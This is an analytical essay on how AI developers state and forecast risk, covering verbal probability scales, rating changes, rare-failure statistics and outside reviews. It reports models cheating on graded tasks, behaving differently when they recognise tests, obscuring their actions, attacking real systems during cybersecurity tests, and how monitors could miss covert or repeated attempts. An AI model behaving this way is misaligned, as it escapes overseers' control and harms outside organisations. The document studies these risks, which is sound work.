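Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's interpretations again drifted towards 50%. Printing the numbers again helped, and also made it easier for people to tell the terms apart.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test of the intelligence scale in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), with 924 participants. Some could click to open the table, some saw the numbers when they moved the mouse over a term, and some saw them in brackets in the text. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had no guide. A definition in an appendix is therefore not enough, and even a definition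 in the sentence left about a third of interpretations outside the intended range.

If the same drift affects AI reports, readers will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, and the error will be proportionally largest for the smallest risks. These experiments did not test phrases such as "very low risk", which cover severity as well as probability, so how readers understand them is an open question. Developers also seldom attach numbers to these phrases, which leaves readers with even less to go on.

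The numbers in "very unlikely (5–20%)" define the term, but readers can mistake them for the analyst's margin of error. A developer with its own range of estimates should print that range and label it.

### Strength of knowledge

Some risk researchers prefer to attach a *strength of knowledge* statement to each probability, rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI evaluations and reports some consensus among risk researchers that a probability with such a statement is more informative and easier to justify than one with other descriptions of uncertainty.

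Part of the argument is that uncertainty can come from chance, such as which hospital a criminal happens to pick, or from ignorance, such as not knowing whether the model helps criminals at all. Better evidence reduces only ignorance, so a decision-maker who knows that ignorance is the main problem can fund more tests.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest giving a range of probabilities when knowledge is poor. An evaluator might put the chance that a model produces false information at between 25% and 50%, which is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one. In their review of research on bias in hiring software, three quarters of the results came with no estimate of how much they could vary.

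The usual criteria come from Flage and Aven (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the process is well understood. It is weak if even one of these conditions fails badly, for instance if the data are missing. Careful assessors working with poor data should give a weak rating, so the rating is not a criticism of them.

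One objection is that "moderate" knowledge is as vague as "likely", and harder to test. A forecaster who gives many 20% chances can check whether about a fifth of the events happened, but she has no similar way to check whether her knowledge was "moderate" rather than "weak". A company could also call its confidence low every time and never be wrong. And if one bad failure is enough for a weak rating, nearly every entry in an AI risk report would get one, including the hospital entry, so readers couldn't use the label to tell entries apart.

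*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) attributes much of the vagueness to the word "confidence", which can refer to the reliability of the evidence, the range of views that reasonable people could hold, or how far new information might move the estimate. In its experiments, national security professionals responded differently to each of these, and even inexperienced forecasters could tell them apart.

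This suggests that specific statements answer the objection better than a finer scale would. Instead of "low confidence", a developer can say, for example, that the tests included no defenders, that its experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 6%, and that one more test could double the estimate. Readers can dispute each of these statements, and the last one can turn out to be wrong. Even someone who thinks a probability already expresses all of a forecaster's uncertainty should want to know how much it could change, as the example of the official with the pathogen shows.

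### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has used versions of this phrase since October 2025, when Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The phrase means that the risk is small, but not small enough to ignore. It gives no number for either limit and no information about the evidence.

ICD 203 would have required Anthropic to split its February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", into two sentences. Readers also can't tell from the rating what is uncertain. It could be the number of people who would try, how much a model helps them, or the number of deaths, and the true risk could be higher or lower than "low".

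"Risk" adds another difficulty because it combines likelihood with severity. If two threats are both "low risk" in the same sense, and one would do a hundred times as much damage as the other, the more damaging one must be about a hundred times less likely. Readers can't tell from the wording whether a company's staff reasoned that way or used "low" for anything they don't expect to happen.

METR's review of a separate Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, is a better example. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Readers learn the rating, the doubts about it, and a reason for trusting it that would no longer hold after one major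 incident.

A rating may also be right even when the evidence for it is too weak. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR criticized the "very low" rating for automated research because the evidence did not support enough confidence in it. METR did not claim that the risk was high.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings for harmful action by its own models have changed as follows.

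| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic believed that the risk had risen, but it kept the rating at "very low" and added a clause. In August it raised the rating, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. Someone who followed only the headline word would have been misled about when Anthropic believed the risk had risen.

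Anthropic built the August assessment from eight claims, which a later section examines. In the report, as quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic attributes the new rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but says its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. Senior staff had argued on both sides, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic commissioned from its own model and printed in the report.

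The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less sure. Much of its case depends on being able to notice when its models misbehave. thezvi points out that one of its evaluations had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three attacks on real websites, and that staff found out only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a later post on the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. If the checks can miss that, a clean result from them is weaker evidence than it seemed in February.

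Growing uncertainty can also raise the estimated risk, if that estimate is an average over the possible cases. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its safety argument is sound. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and if it isn't, the chance is 2%. The average is 0.29% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%). After an incident, the company is only 80% sure, and the average rises to 0.48%, even though the chance if the argument is sound is still 0.1%. An estimate close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so it can be reasonable to move from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty.

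The company could respond in different ways, however. In this example, better evidence that restored 90% trust would bring the average back to 0.29%, with the models unchanged. Stronger safeguards that halved the 2% would bring it to 0.28%, even if the company learned nothing new. A board choosing between these responses needs all three inputs, and the word "low" doesn't provide any of them.

In the August report, Anthropic also restated its February rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low", but for a different reason. It had found that its filters had not covered about 50,000 contractors. Staff reviewed flagged conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but they also thought it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere. Readers can therefore tell what went wrong and what to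 fix. For automated research, the company rated the risk "low" and separately said that it was less confident than in earlier reports, according to a news report carried by Webull. Stating confidence separately is closer to what ICD 203 would require.

A reader who sees only that a rating rose from "very low" to "low" can infer little more than that someone at Anthropic became more worried. The models had also changed, and Anthropic's threshold for "low" may have changed too, because, as thezvi notes, the terms have no strict definition. He would have been inclined to choose "medium". He also observes that Anthropic rated one component of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so an overall rating of "very low" would have been hard to justify. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one component, unless the terms mean different things in the two ratings.

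Outside review has not settled this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Two parties can agree on a rating but disagree about how well it is supported. Anthropic could have shown its own disagreement by writing "low (very low)" instead of "low", following the European avalanche matrix, which prints a second level in brackets where experts are divided.

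### Precautionary designations

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a capability threshold without having shown that it did. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold.

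"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence. It is compatible with a 2% chance that the model has the capability and with a 70% chance, and whether testers can say it depends on how hard they looked. Suppose they rule out an attack only if the model's true success rate is below 5%. After ten failures in ten attempts, the rate could still be as high as 31%, so they cannot rule it out. After a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with the same model, the upper limit is about 3.6%, so they can.

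The phrase also describes capability, not the likelihood of harm. A precautionary designation may even reduce that likelihood by triggering stronger safeguards. Someone who measured danger by counting designations could therefore conclude that it was rising when the company had only become more careful.

The designation is still informative, because a company wouldn't take burdensome precautions over a model far below the threshold. But a reader who wants a likelihood has to ask for one separately, along with the inconclusive test results.

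### The ransomware entry

The entry below covers the invented hospital example and has all seven parts. It uses the figures from the earlier sections and adds a few details about testing.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Criminal groups without specialist staff use the model to lock hospital systems in one country and demand payment. The model helps mainly with moving from an infected office computer to patient records. We expect 200 serious attempts in 2027, 60 of them using the model. |
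| Test evidence | With refusals removed, the model broke into 15 of 100 copies of a hospital network (95% interval 9–24%). The copies had no defenders. Allowing for defenders, our experts estimate that 3% of real attempts would succeed (range 2–6%), compared with 2% without AI. |
| Safeguards | Filters made the model useless in two thirds of test attacks. They would not affect a stolen copy. |
| Likelihood | Without the model, we expect four successful attacks in 2027. If the filters work as they did in tests, the model adds 0.2, which is an 18% chance of at least one extra attack (range 0–55%). If they fail, it adds 0.6, a 45% chance (range 0–91%). |
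| Severity | A typical successful attack costs $5 million. About one in 50 spreads through shared software and costs $1 billion. The chance that the model causes an extra attack of that size is about 0.4% with working filters and 1.2% without. |
| Confidence | Low for the model's effect. Nobody has observed how many criminals will use it, the tests had no defenders, and our experts disagreed. One new study could double or halve our figures. Moderate for the four attacks without the model and for the $5 million, which come from incident records. Low for the billion-dollar case, which is too rare to check. |
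| What would change this | We would raise the estimate if the model broke into a defended copy in more than 5 of 100 attempts, and switch to the higher figures if a reliable way past the filters became public or someone stole the model. We would lower it if a trial found that novices did no better with the model than without it. |

The ranges are based only on the experts' 2% to 6% and treat everything else as known. The real uncertainty is therefore wider, which is one reason for the low confidence. The entry doesn't use a word such as "unlikely" for the main estimate because a range from 0 to 55% spans four of the seven terms in ICD 203, and choosing one would hide the fact that the other three also apply.

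The developer also rates its confidence in each figure, since a hospital can safely budget on the $5 million while treating the 18% as a rough guide. For a reader in a hurry, the developer could write: "We estimate an 18% chance that the model causes at least one extra successful attack on a hospital in 2027, with a range of 0 to 55%. We have low confidence in this estimate because our tests had no defenders and we do not know how many criminals will use the model."

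Suppose an incident then convinces some of the experts that the success rate could be as high as 8%, while their best estimate stays at 3%. In the next edition, the 18% would stay the same and the top of the range would rise from 55% to 70%. Readers could see that the developer had become less sure but had not changed its best estimate.

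## Why a model's own behaviour is harder to forecast

The ransomware entry starts from 200 attempts a year, a figure taken from records of human crime. Forecasters have no such figure for a model's own behaviour, because serious cases are few and developers replace their models every few months. Thousands of copies of a model may also be running at once, all liable to the same fault. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it.

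### Few cases, new models and many copies

A developer can use the behaviour of its earlier models to forecast that of a new one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, argues that if earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals, heavy use would have produced warning signs. Anthropic had seen none, so similar training should give a similar result. But it put less weight on this argument than before, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Past behaviour is least useful for forecasting a model much stronger than the last one, which is also the model people most want a forecast for.

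The size of the jump is also getting harder to measure. Anthropic wrote in its August report, as quoted by Axios, that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

Copies of a model share its faults, so they may fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and staff soon notice the problem. If they all fail in response to the same trigger, such as a software update that gives them new access, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten a day in both cases. But a month's trial would have a 97% chance of missing the shared fault, and the company would have a 31% chance of encountering it within a year.

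Anthropic reported a similar, small-scale case from a 2026 cybersecurity test, in which four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. The runs had no contact with one another, but each was the same model in the same situation, and each made the same mistake. An entry on a model's own conduct therefore needs estimates of both how often one copy fails and how many copies could fail at once.

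### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model and sees no harmful behaviour. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and lower when *p* is higher, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of tests with no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

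A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number may well be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests 99% of the time, then fail about 100 times in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need to run about 30 million tests without a failure. It would also have to repeat the tests for the next model, unless it could show that the two models behave alike.

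Even the 0.3% holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the model recognises 980 of the 1,000 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the upper bound rises to 14%. The developer can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

Evaluators can also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, instead of testing inputs at random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. A search can also find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

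### Forecasting from near misses

A query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the fiftieth try, so a test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely a harmful answer is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this likelihood to forecast failures that no test has yet produced, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few highest. The researchers therefore study how the highest value grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. They assume that, for large *n*,

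−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

and estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest values in their sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*, it reaches 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 2%, although a developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

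In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The researchers also tried the method on the model's own behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the background instructions to give the model different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the bad option. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the probability of choosing the bad option had never passed 50% in the sample. When they forecast what share of instructions would lead the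 model to choose the bad option, they were typically off by a factor of about eleven, while a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

A forecast of 100 failures when the true number could be nine or 1,100 is rough, but more useful than a bound that allows anything from zero to 30,000. However, the method assumes that the sampled queries resemble those the model will meet in use. Jones and colleagues also tested it on at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 tests to 10 million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue, but checking would be too expensive. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does with real tools. Finally, researchers can only measure the probability of behaviours they have thought to look for.

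### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that could identify users. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they took the same measurements in real traffic so they could score their forecasts, much as storm forecasters do.

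When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For categories of forbidden content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same from the previous model. Its worst forecast was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2.

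Replays still miss the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Old conversations also can't show how a model will behave with tools that its predecessor didn't have.

### Models that recognise tests

The same researchers measured evaluation awareness by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of standard tests, real conversations and replayed conversations came from a test. The copies identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. They mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5.4% than to the rate for standard tests.

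A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also measured how often the model reasoned about how people might be overseeing or grading it. It did so in 62 to 76% of tests for misaligned behaviour, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

An experiment in Anthropic's August report, which thezvi describes, suggests that a model's awareness of being evaluated can change the result. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores, including by exploiting flaws in the marking. The model often cheated on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the tasks as a check for cheating, and it often reasoned that the evaluators wanted it not to cheat. Before this training, the model behaved about the same either way. Evaluation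 awareness may therefore distort results most for the models that evaluators have the greatest need to catch.

### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Counting and extrapolation don't yet work for the rarest failures, so Anthropic supports its misalignment rating with a chain of claims. In April the argument had two main parts, the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds, and by August it had become more elaborate.

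Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that remains after safeguards. It focuses on misalignment that nobody introduced deliberately and that could cause harm through one of its eight pathways. It divides this risk into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is misbehaviour the company has reason to think exists, such as breaking rules to finish a difficult task. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment is severe and would appear in a wide range of situations. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment is also severe but appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

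For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would cause, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards leave unmitigated. Anthropic expresses its judgements in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
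| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic's argument therefore differs between rows of the table. It accepts that known misalignment occurs and relies on the harm being small. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on the probability being low, because it is only somewhat confident that it could limit the harm. To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also claims that the eight pathways are an adequate guide to the risk and that people are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by deliberately making a model misaligned.

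In thezvi's view, the multiplication is true by definition but not obviously useful, because nobody knows how to measure the factors. It at least lets critics say which factor they dispute. But "very low" multiplied by "somewhat low" has no definite value, so readers can't check whether the overall rating follows from the factors.

### If models could hide misconduct

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Its evidence is that the models do poorly in tests of concealing their reasoning and actions. Several factors in the table depend on this claim, although it isn't one of the factors itself.

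Suppose a company initially puts the chance that its new model has a severe, pervasive misalignment at 5%. If its audits would catch 95% of such models, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 0.3%. If such models can hide their misalignment, so that audits would catch only 20% of them, a clean audit lowers it only to 4%. Suppose monitoring also works less well on a model that can hide, so that safeguards leave 90% of the harm unmitigated instead of 40%. If the company wrongly claims that its model can't hide, it gets both figures wrong, and the risk is about 35 times higher than it estimated.

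On balance, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those too. Anthropic concedes that it could be wrong. In April, it also disclosed that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

A similar objection applies to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. As thezvi points out, the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave widely in real use and still pass every audit. Anthropic says it is less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about the pervasive kind, and thezvi finds its argument here weak because it relies mostly on the company's experience.

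Anthropic supports its claims about safeguards by arguing that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would probably detect at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they catch at least one of 20 attempts 99% of the time. But if they always catch one fifth of the types of attempt and never catch the rest, a model that repeats the same type 20 times has an 80% chance of escaping notice. Early attempts might also look like the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate, which is one of thezvi's reasons for doubting the argument.

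A lack of attempts may also become weaker evidence against future misconduct as models improve. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught might not act until it expects to succeed, so misconduct could begin suddenly. In April, Anthropic accepted that this was possible in principle but considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model would follow such a strategy without earlier failures that revealed it.

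Thezvi also objects to the claim about the eight pathways. He argues that Anthropic planned its defences with those pathways in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence that it would succeed against others. He doubts the claim about deliberate misalignment as well, because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

The argument left thezvi slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger reasons. He still thinks a near-term catastrophe is clearly unlikely. His objections are mostly reasons for lower confidence and include no evidence that a current model is hiding a dangerous goal. But such evidence would be hard to find if a model could hide one, so its absence should be less reassuring than it would be for a hazard that can't be concealed.

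### METR's judgement of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

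METR grouped the evidence under *means* (the harmful actions that agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It applied these categories to one event, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially in the following months as capabilities improved.

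This is a judgement about what was possible. "Plausibly" sets no lower limit on the probability, so readers can't use it to estimate how many rogue deployments to expect in a year. But METR did state the event, the period and the main thing limiting the danger. It also said which way it expected the danger to move, so readers know that the judgement will become out of date.

METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's rating of "very low" from the same spring, because METR considered whether a small rogue deployment could start, while Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe. Staff might shut down a fragile deployment long before it did serious damage. If agents become better at keeping such a deployment running, Anthropic's rating could become much harder to defend even if METR's conclusion stayed the same.

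The process also limited what METR could publish. Companies could withdraw without public notice, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided obvious comparisons between companies, to protect its working relationships. Readers therefore can't tell whether one of the four was much safer than the others.

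None of the companies could veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. But METR also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies found that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment before reaching Hugging Face. Anthropic's models did not have to break out, because their environments were open by mistake.

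Anthropic has described four such incidents. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's set-up error had left it connected. Three came to light in July. In August, the company found the fourth, which had happened in January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In a separate case, the UK's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, in the incidents it reported in July, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added monitoring that can stop a test as it runs, and it asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is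 sealed.

In two of Anthropic's incidents, the models reasoned that the real internet was a simulation and went on attacking it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Developers usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

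It is hard to establish what the models believed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote. This also weakens the August argument, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places the company looks for misconduct.

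The incidents also show how an average failure rate can hide a dangerous situation. Six of the roughly 141,000 runs in the first search, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of finding none of the six. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise that reproduced features of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted limits. A report should therefore give failure rates for specific situations as well as an overall rate.

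Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time in the same exercise. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how concerning this rate is, or whether the models would behave the same way on the real internet.

Some of Anthropic's findings support its August argument. The models kept to their assigned task, did not try to hide their actions, and showed no sign of goals beyond the task. They were also running without the safeguards of the released versions, and Anthropic found that the filters on one released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, one of its newer monitoring methods, tested on the same three transcripts, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned Anthropic most.

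With so few cases, knowing the cause would help forecasters, as it helps avalanche forecasters when they lack observations. Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is flawed training tasks that a model can complete only, or most easily, by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. None of the public Anthropic models tested behaved as badly.

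This suggests that the number of flawed tasks could be a warning sign. In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults and reinstated them only after fixing them. But it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, and such reasoning had not become more common during training. Nobody yet knows how many flawed tasks it takes to produce one incident.

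## Checking published ratings

Storm forecasters can compare each day's probabilities with the weather that followed and learn over time how good their forecasts are. An AI developer that rates the risk of a catastrophe "very low" gets hardly any such feedback. Outsiders can still check other parts of its report, such as its forecasts about the next model and its claims about safeguards.

### Scoring a forecaster

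A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, storms should follow about 30% of her 30% forecasts. But calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Suppose a town has storms on two days out of ten. One forecaster says 20% every day. Another says 60% on three days, two of which turn out stormy, and 5% on the other seven. Both are well calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to put the car in the garage.

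The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Days | Same forecast daily | Squared error per day | Varied forecast | Squared error per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
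| Two stormy days | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| One dry day that looked stormy | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Seven other dry days | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average over ten days | | 0.16 | | 0.07 |

The forecaster who says 20% every day is repeating the base rate. A forecast's *skill* is the share of the base rate's error that it removes, here 1 − 0.07/0.16, or about 56%. Skill can also be zero or negative. OpenAI's replays of old conversations had no skill overall for GPT-5.4, measured against a baseline that assumes every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same.

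### Why scoring barely works for catastrophes

A rating of "very low" can't be given a Brier score because it isn't a number. Stating a probability instead would not make the rating much easier to check. Suppose twenty reports each give a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the period they cover, and the true chance is 5%. If the periods are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in any of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the true chance were 1%, it would be 82%. After twenty periods without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought 1% and 5% were equally plausible should be only about 70% sure that 1% is correct.

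The chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall below 5% only after 59 reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so that would take 15 to 30 years, and by then nobody would have used the models in the early reports for years. A catastrophe wouldn't show whether the ratings were correct either, because even if every 1% rating was correct, there would be an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty periods.

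The Brier score also does little to penalise an understated risk. As long as nothing happens, a forecast of 0% scores best. Even over thousands of periods with a true risk of 5%, a forecaster who always said 5% would average 0.0475, and one who always said 1% would average 0.0491. Logarithmic scores penalise the error more heavily, but they also need many periods, including some catastrophes, to reveal it.

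According to thezvi, in August 2026 Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons as high as 1 in 50 per decade, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. A decade without a catastrophe would be 98% likely under the first figure and 99.995% likely under the second, so it would hardly help show which is right. Critics therefore have to dispute the inputs. For example, thezvi thinks Anthropic's 5 to 20% chance per decade that someone would release a finished weapon is far too low, especially for accidental releases.

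### What readers can check instead

Readers can check forecasts about the next model within months. The EU Code asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than their existing ones, and STREAM gives credit for predictions about the near future. A developer could also publish a range for each important test. In its August report, Anthropic used a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of problems the company has already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. If Anthropic had forecast a 90% chance that its next model would score between 60% and 75%, readers could check that at the next release. They would also know how soon the company expected to approach 85%.

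Such forecasts can expose overconfidence quickly. If a developer's 90% ranges contained the result only half the time, there would be about a 1% chance of at least nine out of ten containing it. Scores for the same model tend to rise together, so ten tests of one model provide less evidence than ten tests of different models, but a few releases should still be enough to reveal a serious problem.

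A forecast can't be scored if its terms change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A forecast that a model would cross the threshold by summer 2026 might be right under the old wording but wrong under the new. A developer can avoid this by publishing the definition with the forecast and scoring the forecast against it, even if the policy has since changed.

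Minor incidents are common enough that counting them can test a forecast. Suppose a developer predicts that people will find four ways around its filters in the next six months. If the true average is four, the chance of nine or more is 2%. If the true average is twelve, that chance is about 84%, so a threefold underestimate would probably show up within one reporting period.

Few developers publish anything that readers could use to check published ratings. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. But the report includes only some of the cases, so readers can't work out how often misuse happens.

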